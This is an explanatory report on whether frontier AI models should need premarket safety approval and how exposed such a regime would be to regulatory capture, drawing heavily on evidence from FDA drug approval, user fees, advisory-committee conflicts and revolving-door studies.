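# Premarket safety approval for frontier AI models and the risk of regulatory capture

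## What premarket approval and regulatory capture mean

Under premarket approval, a company may not release a product until a regulator has reviewed test evidence and approved it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires this for new medicines, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for new aircraft designs. Since 2023, researchers, company executives and politicians have argued over whether to require it for frontier AI models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available. Such a rule would require a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic to show a regulator that a new model is acceptably safe before releasing it.

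Officials who can withhold premarket approval can hold up a product worth billions of dollars, so companies have a strong reason to try to influence them. Regulatory capture happens when an industry steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own interests. Opponents of premarket approval for AI often predict capture. Whether they are right depends on what approval involves and what would count as evidence of capture.

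### Testing plus a veto

People who ask for an "FDA for AI" can mean many things, because the FDA not only approves drugs but also inspects factories, polices advertising and collects reports of side effects. In *An FDA for AI*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) identify the core of the system as what they call approval regulation, in which the regulator requires a company to run tests before release and then uses the results to decide whether to allow the release.

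The testing requirement and the veto reinforce each other. Drug companies follow the FDA's testing rules closely because they cannot sell a drug without the results. They also expect to submit another drug in a few years, and a good reputation with the regulator can shorten the next review.

Other forms of oversight lack the required tests, the veto, or the link between them. Suppose a developer has finished training a new model and wants to release it next month:

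| Form of oversight | What happens to the model |
|---|---|
| Registration | The developer files details of the model with the government and releases it on schedule. |
| Pre-release access | Government testers get the model early and share their findings. The developer still decides when to release it. |
| Audit | An outside examiner checks the model or the company's safety practices and reports on them. A bad report does not by itself stop the release. |
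| Emergency stop order | The developer releases the model. Officials can order it withdrawn if they find a serious danger. |
| Liability | The developer releases the model. People it harms can sue for damages. |
| Approval | The developer runs the required tests, submits the results and waits. The regulator can refuse. |

A stop order and an approval rule can both keep a model off the market, but they put the burden of proof on different parties. Officials who want to issue a stop order have to show that the model is dangerous, so inconclusive evidence favours the developer. Under an approval rule, the developer has to show that the model is safe enough, so inconclusive evidence keeps the model off the market.

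Carpenter and Ezell contrast approval with several AI rules that don't require it. The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess high-risk systems against set standards before deploying them. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked, required some developers to report test results to the government but not to get its approval. American drug law also began with weaker rules. The 1906 Pure Food and Drugs Act let the government inspect drugs and remove them from sale. Premarket review came in the 1930s, and in 1962 Congress added a requirement to prove effectiveness.

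### Two kinds of error

An approver can err by approving a harmful product or delaying a good one. When a harmful product is approved, the victims know they were harmed, and journalists and legislators can find the official who signed the approval. The people who would have benefited from a delayed product usually never learn that it could have helped them.

Critics of the FDA think this difference makes its officials too cautious. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay in the newsletter Out of Control, calls the uncounted deaths from delay an "invisible graveyard". Its main example is propranolol, a beta blocker that the FDA approved in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, but did not approve for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. According to the essay, experts estimate that this and related delays led to thousands of deaths a year. The essay does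 not estimate how many deaths the FDA prevented by turning drugs down, and both numbers would be needed to judge the agency. The victims of delay are sometimes visible, as in 1988, when more than 1,000 AIDS patients and activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters to demand experimental treatments.

The essay also compares the 10 to 15 years a typical drug takes to get from discovery to registration with the 10 to 15 months an AI model stays current. Waiting for officials takes up the smaller part of the drug timeline, and Carpenter and Ezell point out that the main cost of approval is the experiments done before the agency decides. How long approval would delay an AI model therefore depends mostly on which tests the regulator requires and how long they take.

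AI differs from drugs in two ways. The developer of a model knows what each week off the market costs and can hire lobbyists to oppose the delay. Releasing a harmful model can also be harder to undo than releasing a harmful drug. The FDA can withdraw a drug, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights, the numbers that make it work.

### Stigler's theory of regulation

The modern idea of capture comes largely from the Chicago economist George Stigler. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, but readers have attached it to him ever since.

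Stigler started from the state's power to force people to do things, which no private company has. An industry can use that power to get subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. Subsidies attract new firms that want a share, so an established industry will usually prefer a rule that keeps rivals out. Stigler's examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

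Voters put up with this because each of them loses only a little from any one rule and has little reason to learn about it. The producers gain a lot and are few enough to organise, a point that the online magazine ProMarket (2021) traces to the economist Mancur Olson. Political parties need votes and money, and the industry can help with both.

The evidence in the article is much weaker than its thesis. Stigler's best case concerned American states' limits on truck weights in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to trucks. He found looser limits in states where farmers owned many trucks, where the roads were good, and where long railway hauls made trucks less of a threat. These three factors explained about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheeled trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheeled ones. Stigler then tried to predict when states began to license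 eleven occupations, from barbers to vets, using the size of each occupation and how concentrated it was in cities. Those two factors explained between 1 and 33 percent of the variation, depending on the occupation, and Stigler called the results "not robust". A critique in ProMarket, published fifty years after the article, lists overclaiming first among its weaknesses.

### A stricter standard of proof

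Stigler also recommended working backwards from who gains from a regulation to what its purpose was. The trouble is that every regulation leaves somebody better off, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, therefore set a higher bar. In their definition, capture occurs when the intent and action of the industry itself direct regulation, consistently or repeatedly, away from the public interest and towards the industry's. Somebody who alleges capture should be able to do three things:

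- give an account of the public interest that is specific enough for others to dispute;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry;
- show that the industry acted deliberately to bring about the move, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

The public interest is the hardest of these to define. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests looking to the statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. For AI, this is a practical reason to write the safety standard into law, since outsiders could then measure the regulator's decisions against it.

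An industry's satisfaction with a rule is not enough to prove capture, as a case from early radio shows. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters, and later writers blamed existing stations that wanted to limit competition. David Moss and Jonathan Decker reexamined the historical record and found essentially no evidence of improper pressure, according to Moss and Carpenter's *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*. The decision benefited the stations, but every major interest group had supported it, including listeners and equipment manufacturers.

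Capture also comes in degrees. Moss and Carpenter consider a regulation worth having if its benefits exceed its costs by at least some minimum. Capture is weak if the regulation still meets that minimum after subtracting the loss that capture causes, and strong if it does not. Take a rule with benefits of 100, costs of 60 and a minimum of zero. A capture loss of 30 leaves a net gain of 10, so the public should keep the rule and try to reduce the industry's influence. A loss of 50 leaves the public worse off than with no rule. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare. If they are right, showing that an AI regulator would suffer some capture is not enough to show that it should not exist.

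### How industry influences a regulator

Money is the most obvious route to regulatory capture. Companies can contribute to the campaigns of the politicians who set a regulator's powers and budget. They can also fund the regulator directly through user fees, which they pay to have their products reviewed. The AI Now Institute (2024), a research group that has studied the FDA as a model for AI, warns that how a regulator is funded can unintentionally make it beholden to industry.

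Companies can also offer jobs. The "revolving door" is the movement of staff between a regulator and the companies it regulates. An official who hopes for an industry job later may go easy on a future employer now. Carpenter and Moss mention a telecommunications commissioner who cast a pivotal vote in several industry-friendly decisions and, just over a year later, left to become a vice president at a regulated company. They consider capture plausible in such a case but not proven.

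A regulator can also depend on the industry for information. The political scientist Nolan McCarty argues that in complex fields, officials trying to serve the public may still make decisions that favour companies, because the companies have the specialised knowledge. He adds that this may sometimes be better for the public than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated. The problem is likely to be acute for frontier AI, where the developer knows far more about its model than anyone else and, as Carpenter and Ezell observe, has reasons not to share that knowledge.

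Finally, regulators may come to see the world as the industry does, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture. Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who soon became US attorney general, predicted something like it in an 1892 letter advising a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission. The older such a commission gets, Olney wrote, the more it will take "the business and railroad view of things". The letter is only a prediction by one lawyer with a stake in the matter, though scholars have often quoted it as proof that the railways captured the commission.

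The stricter definition, which requires intent, does not easily cover regulators who share an industry's outlook or depend on it for information, because the industry can benefit from either without planning to. Carpenter and Moss accept that requiring intent may make them miss some cases, but they think false accusations of capture are currently the bigger problem.

### Political control

Elected politicians and their appointees can also direct a regulator's decisions, sometimes in the industry's favour and sometimes against it. This political control is easy to mistake for capture. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, many commentators called the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling, a captured agency. But Christopher Carrigan found that some of the pressure to favour the oil industry came from voters and legislators, who had given the agency goals that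 were hard to reconcile. In a study of mine safety enforcement, Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer found that political appointees had a measurable effect on regulators' actions, in addition to industry's influence.

The remedies differ too. Banning regulators from taking industry jobs would not stop a president from ordering an agency to block a disfavoured company's model. Giving the president more control over the agency might weaken the industry's influence over it but make such an order easier to give.

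### Who has asked for approval, and who opposes it

The public debate intensified in May 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor and critic of the AI industry, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. Altman called for an agency to license the most capable models. Marcus asked for an FDA-like regime to weigh the risks and benefits of large-scale deployments. Libertarian writers opposed the idea almost immediately.

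Anthropic initially favoured transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety tests and report incidents. In June 2026 its chief executive, Amodei, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that these were no longer enough, citing the ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find security flaws in software. He proposed a system modelled on the FAA that would require third-party testing of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control and automated AI research that could speed up the other dangers. The government could block or reverse a release, but only over those four risks and with safeguards against political favouritism.

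Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, compared AI approval to drug approval in a podcast interview in October 2026. *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (IT之家, a Chinese technology site, 2026) reports his argument that drug companies have to convince the FDA, which costs them about a billion dollars, and that AI should face at least the same requirement. He had just attended a private briefing for US senators. *Hinton最新访谈* (Huxiu, 2026) reports that the briefing left him slightly more hopeful, although he noted that senators who attend such briefings already worry about AI.

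Opposition to premarket approval had sharpened that spring, after the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett suggested that advanced models might have to be "proven safe" before release, as drugs are. Castro responded in May for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*. He compares AI models to speech and publishing, which generally don't need prior approval under American law. He also argues that reviews would take too long, that foreign developers would carry on regardless, and that technical decisions would become political. He would rather give more money to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models in partnership with their developers.

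The libertarian Cato Institute also opposes approval, which it expects to lead to capture and political interference. But in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, Londoño (2026) wrote for Cato in July that the informal vetting that followed a June executive order could be worse than a formal system. Under a law passed by Congress, officials would at least have to publish their reasons, and companies could appeal.

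### Do large developers want a gate?

Altman and Amodei run two of the companies that an approval rule would cover, so a follower of Stigler would ask what they stand to gain from one. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman, who built on Stigler's work, notes that large drug companies can bear the cost of FDA requirements far more easily than small innovators. The Out of Control essay applies the point to AI, where big developers can afford lawyers and a delayed launch but start-ups, universities and open-source projects cannot.

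Large firms' cost advantage is real, but it can exist even when nobody has captured the regulator. A rule can also limit it. Amodei's computing threshold would exempt most small developers, though not a new company trying to train a frontier model. Moss and Carpenter add that companies today probably try to weaken regulation more often than to use it against competitors. If so, a captured AI regulator would be more likely to approve large developers' models on thin evidence than to keep their rivals out of the market.

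None of this settles what the large developers want. Stigler conjectured that the more concentrated an industry is, the more it can spend on getting the laws it prefers, and only a few companies build frontier models. Critics could make a stronger case from the details of a proposed rule. If the rule required tests that cost more than the risks justify, or exempted models already on the market, and the leading developers had lobbied for those terms, that would be the kind of evidence Carpenter and Moss ask for.

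## US drug approval: company fees and review deadlines

The FDA decides whether a company may sell a new drug, and drug companies pay for most of the review. Every five years, they negotiate with the agency over how quickly it should decide. If industry funding leads to capture, drug approval is a natural place to look for it.

### From first trial to pharmacy

A company usually starts by testing a compound in cells and animals. Before giving it to people, it sends the results and a trial plan to the FDA, which has 30 days to object. Human testing normally has three phases:

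- Phase 1 trials typically involve 20 to 100 people and look for a safe dose.
- Phase 2 trials involve up to several hundred patients and look for common side effects and early signs that the drug works.
- Phase 3 trials involve hundreds or thousands of patients and usually compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment.

Most drugs fail during development. If a drug succeeds, the company submits an application with its data on chemistry, manufacturing, pharmacology and clinical results. The FDA takes up to 60 days to check that the application is complete enough to review. Its specialists then write separate assessments of the medical, chemical, statistical and other evidence, and inspectors may visit the factory.

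The FDA then either approves the drug or sends a "complete response letter", which lists the problems the company must fix before trying again. Of the applications filed in fiscal year 2024, the agency approved 76 percent of priority ones and 68 percent of standard ones in the first round, according to preliminary figures in the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Act FY 2025*. Priority status goes to drugs that could significantly improve on existing treatments.

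After approval, the company must still report side effects, and the FDA can require more studies, new warnings or limits on who may prescribe the drug.

### The evidence a company must provide

Since 1962 the law has required "substantial evidence" that a drug works. This means evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" from which qualified experts could conclude that the drug has the effect the company claims. The FDA long interpreted this as requiring two convincing trials, though since 1997 the law has also let it accept one trial with confirmatory evidence.

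The company must separately show that the drug is safe for its intended use. No drug is completely safe, so reviewers weigh each drug's risks against its benefits. They may accept side effects in a cancer drug that they would reject in a headache pill. The burden of proof is on the company, so the FDA must refuse approval if the trials are inconclusive or provide too little information about safety.

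This standard depends on knowing what the product is for. The AI Now Institute argues that FDA-style testing therefore suits specific applications of AI better than general-purpose models, whose harms may be impossible to list in advance.

The FDA can also approve a drug on weaker evidence if the disease is serious. Under accelerated approval, which began in 1992, a company can win approval by showing that its drug changes something "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, such as the size of a tumour. The company must then run further trials to confirm that patients live longer or feel better.

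Officials may struggle to remove a drug approved through this route if the later trial fails. The FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A large trial found no benefit in 2019, but the company contested the FDA's proposal to withdraw the drug, which stayed on the market until 2023. By then, Congress had passed a law that simplified withdrawal and let the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before approval. The best-known dispute over accelerated approval, about the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, also involved the FDA's outside advisers.

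### What companies pay

By the early 1990s the FDA had too few reviewers, and companies were waiting years for decisions. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the agency charge companies fees and use the money to hire more staff. The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* lists fiscal year 2027 fees of $4,600,753 for an application with clinical data and $416,857 a year for each approved product, with a limit of five product fees per application each year.

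User fees covered 7 percent of the cost of the drug review programme in 1993, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024). By fiscal year 2025 they covered 77 percent, or $1.36 billion of $1.76 billion, as FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025* shows.

The fees don't reward the FDA for approving any particular drug. A company pays the application fee when it applies, whatever the outcome. The annual fees, charged only on approved products, are meant to raise 80 percent of the money. But a formula in the law sets the total the FDA aims to collect each year, so an extra approval mostly divides the same total among more products. The agency also pools the money instead of spending each company's fee on that company's application.

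The fees also do not keep out every small competitor, though Stigler's theory might suggest they would. In fiscal year 2025, waivers and exceptions covered about 43 percent of applications, measured in full-fee equivalents. Most of these waivers and exceptions were for rare-disease drugs, and about a fifth were for small businesses submitting their first application.

The greater risk is that the FDA could not do its job without the fees. Congress tried to prevent this by requiring a minimum amount of public spending on drug review, but it tied the minimum to what the FDA spent in 1997, adjusted for inflation. The minimum for 2025 was $288 million and actual public spending was $399 million, so Congress could have cut more than $100 million without going below the minimum.

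*Preserving PDUFA Is Critical for US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, warns that recent cuts threaten the balance between user fees and public money. The Trump administration had eliminated 3,500 FDA positions, nearly a fifth of the workforce. ITIF supports user fees but does not want them to replace public funding.

### What companies get in return

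In exchange for the fees, the FDA promises to meet deadlines. For 90 percent of new drugs with a novel active ingredient, it aims to decide within ten months of accepting a standard application for review, or six months for a priority one. Refusing a drug on time also counts as meeting the deadline. Of the applications filed in fiscal year 2024, it decided 38 of 40 priority cases on time and 27 of the 29 standard cases that had come due.

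Reviews became much faster after 1992: the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to Wall Street Journal figures in KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) reports that the median time to approval is now 12 months for standard applications and 8 months for priority ones. The Chamber, which lobbies for business, attributes the faster reviews to the user-fee programme.

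### Do deadlines make drugs less safe?

A deadline could push reviewers to approve a drug before they have resolved their doubts. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn tested this in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008). They found that approvals clustered in the weeks before deadlines, and they compared drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times.

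The drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a black-box warning, the most serious warning on a drug label. The withdrawal estimate was very uncertain (95 percent confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8) because withdrawals are rare.

The FDA replied that it could not reproduce the numbers. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* also reports that Douglas Throckmorton, a senior official in the FDA's drug centre, objected that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline.

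Carpenter acknowledged errors in the data, corrected them and added more recent cases. According to Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds*, the new analysis found that 15 percent of the 88 drugs approved just before a deadline later had a severe safety problem (a withdrawal or a black-box warning), compared with 5 percent of the 226 others. That is about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so moving a few between the groups would noticeably change the result.

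Even with perfect data, the comparison would not prove that deadlines caused the problems. Reviewers may approve straightforward drugs early and spend longer on difficult ones. The drugs approved near the deadline would then have more hidden risks, and might have caused as many problems even after a longer review.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) used a more detailed dataset and again linked approvals just before deadlines to more safety problems. Their data on the FDA's advisory committees suggested that this may be because deadlines cut short the discussion late in a review. But in *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli accused them of leaving out obvious alternative explanations and using data with several clear errors. Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had also disputed the 2008 study, so both sides had already taken a position.

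In *The Risk We Bear* (2008), the economist Mary Olson found that drugs approved between 1990 and 2001 had more reports of serious adverse reactions if they were reviewed faster, after allowing for other differences between the drugs. Her results are a useful separate check because they don't depend on grouping approvals by when they fell relative to a deadline. However, doctors and patients report adverse reactions voluntarily, and a report doesn't establish that the drug caused the reaction.

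Together, these studies make it plausible that time pressure let some unsafe drugs through, but they don't establish how many. Since the first study, the FDA has also given reviewers about two more months for novel drugs by counting the deadline from the end of the 60-day check instead of from the date the company submits its application.

### The drug lag

Critics of the FDA have long complained of a "drug lag", in which patients elsewhere get new medicines years before Americans do. When Congress passed the user-fee law, regulators outside the United States were the first to approve 70 percent of new medicines. The Chamber of Commerce reports that the FDA is now the first to approve about 70 percent.

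The strongest version of the criticism rests on this reversal. In 1992 Congress gave the FDA more reviewers and a timetable without lowering the standard of evidence, and the FDA reached decisions much sooner. Much of the earlier waiting had therefore done nothing to protect patients. Applications had sat in a queue while people who might have benefited got sicker or died.

In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster access to drugs under the user-fee law saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They also estimated that drugs submitted in the law's first ten years and later withdrawn for safety reasons caused the loss of at most 56,000 years of life. Even the lowest estimate of the benefit exceeds the highest estimate of the harm by 84,000 years.

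Philipson and colleagues estimated the economic value of getting drugs sooner and converted it into years of life, so these figures are not counts of patients who lived or died. They left out harm from drugs that stayed on the market with new warnings, but the gap is large enough that a moderate undercount of the harm would not reverse the result.

The critics' broader complaint is that some drugs are never developed because the required trials cost too much, a problem that faster reviews would not solve. Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 effectiveness requirement had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching the American market each year.

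But some of the missing drugs would have been useless. When the FDA applied the effectiveness standard to 3,443 products already on sale, it found about 1,050 ineffective. Delay has also protected Americans from a disaster. In 1960 and 1961 the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept asking for more safety data on thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe, until doctors there discovered that it caused severe birth defects. More than 10,000 children worldwide were affected, but very few were American.

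The drug-lag evidence is therefore a strong argument against understaffing the regulator and a weaker one against premarket approval itself. The deadline studies and the Philipson estimate can both be right, since faster review may have helped patients overall even if some rushed decisions harmed them. None of the studies can show whether extra staff alone could have produced most of the speedup, because Congress introduced the funding and the deadlines together.

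### Who negotiates the terms

The user-fee law expires every five years, and the FDA negotiates the terms of each renewal with the industry before sending them to Congress. Legislators often treat the renewal as a bill they must pass, because the agency relies on the money. The Congressional Research Service says Congress has generally accepted the negotiated terms unchanged. The AI Now Institute says the FDA has to submit its budgets to the companies paying the fees, and considers this a significant weakening of the agency's power.

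The current law runs until September 30, 2027, and the FDA and the industry have already agreed on its successor. The agreement took 127 negotiating sessions, according to Orelli (2026) in *BIO 2026*. The minutes of one March session list seven industry representatives, including people from Amgen, Pfizer, Vertex and Bayer (FDA, 2026).

Patient and consumer groups had seven consultation meetings. At the sixth, in April, they raised concerns about public health outcomes, transparency and independent researchers' access to data (FDA, 2026). The seventh lasted half an hour, and its stated purpose was to confirm that the negotiations with industry had ended (FDA, 2026).

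The industry won what BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026) calls a key concession. The Trump administration wanted companies to run more of their early trials in the United States, and the FDA had proposed a $10 million penalty for testing a drug in people overseas first. By April the negotiators had replaced the penalty with a fee cut of about $2 million for companies that did this testing in the US.

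In August the FDA released a draft of the agreement for public comment. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) reports that the fee cut, a 50 percent reduction in the application fee, is proposed in the FDA's accompanying notice rather than in the draft, and that Congress would have to enact it. The draft provides for an outside assessment of first-round reviews, which would look for ways to reduce avoidable refusals and missed deadlines. Reviewers could extend a deadline once, by three months, while a company fixes problems at its factory. The FDA must send the final terms to Congress by January 15, 2027. RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup* reports an FDA official as saying in November that the midterm elections were unlikely to affect the renewal.

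Companies have far more access to these negotiations than patients do. That access alone is not capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition, which also requires the industry's influence to move policy away from the public interest. Faster review served the industry, but many patients wanted it too and, by the best available estimate, gained from it. The concession on overseas trials saved companies money without changing the evidence they need for approval. The user-fee system looks like a defensible trade that somewhat reduces safety, but it also gives the industry a regular opportunity to ask for more.

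### Priority vouchers

In June 2025 the FDA introduced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher programme, which aimed to review selected drugs in one or two months, outside the negotiated deadlines. Companies could qualify by meeting an urgent medical need, but also by moving manufacturing to the United States or making a drug more affordable. In November 2025 Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk received vouchers for obesity drugs on the same day they announced price agreements with the Trump administration.

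Political control is a greater concern here than capture. The user-fee deadlines apply to every company that submits the same type of application, whereas officials choose who gets a voucher. Their discretion gives companies a reason to please the administration on prices and factory locations, neither of which helps a reviewer judge whether a drug is safe.

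## US drug approval: advisers and staff with industry ties

Besides paying user fees to the FDA, companies can have ties to the individuals who judge their drugs. An outside adviser may own shares in a company or consult for it, and an FDA employee may hope to work there one day. Conflict-of-interest rules are meant to keep such ties from affecting decisions.

### The rules on financial interests

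The main federal rule on conflicts of interest is a criminal law, section 208 of title 18 of the U.S. Code. It forbids officials from taking part in a government matter if they or their close family have a financial interest in it. It also covers outside experts who advise the government part-time.

Suppose an FDA official owns shares in a company that has applied for drug approval. Once she discloses the shares, she can sell them (divestment) or keep them and stay out of the review (recusal). The agency can also grant her a waiver, which lets her keep the shares and take part.

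The Office of Government Ethics describes two kinds of waiver in its guide to *18 U.S.C. § 208*. One is for interests too small to affect the integrity of the official's work. The other is only for advisory committee members, and *5 C.F.R. Subpart C* requires the agency to certify that its need for the member's services outweighs the potential for a conflict. An agency can therefore accept a larger conflict from a specialist it can't easily replace.

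Section 208 also applies to officials who are negotiating a job with an affected company, but not to those who only hope for one. Other rules limit what officials can do after they leave. When Robert Khuzami, a former head of enforcement at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), joined a large law firm, he could not appear before the SEC on behalf of the firm's clients for a year. *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm*, by the watchdog group POGO, points out that he could still advise his new colleagues behind the scenes.

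### How the FDA screens its advisers

The FDA often asks a committee of outside experts about a difficult drug before making its decision. The committees average about ten standing members. Most are doctors and researchers, while others represent patients, consumers and industry. The industry representative cannot vote. The FDA doesn't have to follow the committee's advice but usually does. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) examined 409 meetings between 2010 and 2021 and found that 88 percent of the FDA's actions matched the committee's vote, and that the agency convened committees less often over time.

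Before each meeting, advisers list their relevant financial interests on a confidential form. FDA staff then decide whether anyone has a conflict and, if so, whether to exclude that person or grant a waiver. In 2007 Congress reduced the number of advisers with conflicts who could serve and the size of the conflicts the FDA could waive.

The screening is weaker for indirect ties. In *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) studied 234 committee meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38 percent of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies. At 11 percent, the group's donors included the company whose drug the committee was discussing.

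The FDA treats this kind of tie as an "appearance issue", which does not require recusal. It can authorise the person to take part, and it has never published these authorisations. Some representatives may not report the tie, because the section of the form for it is vaguely titled "Other Involvements" and takes up about 2 percent of the page space.

### Do financial ties change votes?

Peter Lurie of the consumer group Public Citizen led the first large study of drug advisers' ties to industry, *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (2006), which examined transcripts of 221 drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. At least one voting participant disclosed a conflict at 73 percent of the meetings, yet only 1 percent of committee members' appearances led to recusal.

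Across 76 meetings with a clear vote on a particular drug, advisers with any conflict of interest were 10 percent more likely to vote for the drug than advisers without one (95 percent confidence interval 3 to 17 percent). Excluding the votes of advisers with conflicts would have made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at 8, but would not have changed the outcome of any meeting.

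The effect came from advisers with ties to the applicant's competitors, who were 20 percent more likely to vote for the drug. The FDA objected that these advisers were voting against their own financial interests. *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009), a study for the agency, extended the data to early 2008 and added committees on medical devices and biological products. It found no evidence that advisers tended to vote in their own interests.

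Lurie and colleagues suggested that a tie to any drug company might signal a generally favourable attitude to the industry, which would be closer to cultural capture than to bribery. They had only 11 usable meetings at which an adviser had a tie to the applicant itself, too few to detect anything but a very large bias.

*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) uses far more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 advisers between 1997 and 2011. It separates advisers with ties only to the applicant from those who also had ties to its competitors. The study reports odds ratios, which the last column below converts into the chance that an adviser votes for the applicant if a colleague with no ties has a 50 percent chance of doing so.

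| Adviser's ties | Odds ratio | Chance of a favourable vote |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| Applicant and its competitors | 1.16 (not statistically significant) | 54% |
| Applicant only | 1.49 | 60% |
| Member of advisory boards for the applicant only | 4.97 | 83% |

The difference may arise because an adviser who works for several rival companies has less reason to please any one of them. Companies may invite experts who already think well of their products to join their advisory boards, so the very high figure for advisory boards doesn't prove that membership changes people's minds.

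A study that pools all conflicts could easily miss this pattern. The Searle Civil Justice Institute's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2013) analysed 5,719 votes and found that experts with conflicts voted for approval 64.2 percent of the time and those without 62.6 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Nearly nine in ten conflicts in its later data involved a competitor, and only about a quarter involved the applicant. The institute's board of overseers included lawyers from Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline, although the report was independently peer reviewed.

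Even a small average bias can matter when a vote is close. In 2005 a committee considered the risks of three related painkillers, including Vioxx, which its maker had withdrawn the year before. Advisers who had received consulting fees from the manufacturers cast 93 percent of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56 percent for advisers without conflicts. If the conflicted advisers had not voted, the committee would have opposed the sale of two of the three drugs. Lurie and colleagues describe this meeting but left it out of their analysis because it fell outside their study period and the FDA did not classify it as a meeting about a specific product.

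### The revolving door

Advisers disclose the ties they already have, but it is harder to police which jobs FDA reviewers take later. Bien and Prasad (2016) traced the later careers of the FDA's cancer-drug reviewers. Career histories can show how many reviewers take industry jobs, but not whether they were lenient beforehand. Two studies of other agencies come closer to answering this because they link officials' later jobs to their earlier decisions.

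The first concerns the US patent office, where examiners decide whether to grant each application. Inventors usually apply through law firms, which like to recruit former examiners. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, matched more than one million applications to the examiners who handled them and the firms that later hired those examiners. Examiners who left for private practice granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to their future employers than to other firms.

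Perhaps examiners simply preferred to work for firms with good applications. Several checks make that unlikely:

- Applications go to examiners more or less at random within each technical field, so examiners could not pick out the easy ones.
- The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring.
- Examiners who later left were also more generous to firms near the university they had attended, where they were more likely to find a job. Examiners who stayed at the patent office showed no such pattern.
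- Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21 to 27 percent fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that they were of lower quality.

Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that none of this requires an explicit deal. An examiner may just avoid annoying a firm that could one day offer them a job.

By contrast, research on SEC lawyers suggests that the prospect of a private-sector job can make regulators tougher. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) tracked 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31 percent of them left for private law firms. Those who left had been no more lenient on average than their colleagues, and those who joined firms specialising in SEC cases had been tougher. Compared with a firm in the middle of the specialisation scale,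 a future employer at the 75th percentile was associated with 28 percent higher damages and a higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and of charges against the chief executive. The likely reason is that law firms defending clients against the SEC want to hire lawyers who have shown they can win.

However, some outcomes were weaker when lawyers who joined specialist firms had worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or when their new firm employed many former SEC staff. The study also covers only what happened after the SEC filed charges, so it could not detect whether a lawyer had done a future employer a favour by not bringing a case. An investigator at POGO, quoted in the New York Times, raised a similar objection that current and former staff had often been in contact long before a case reached court.

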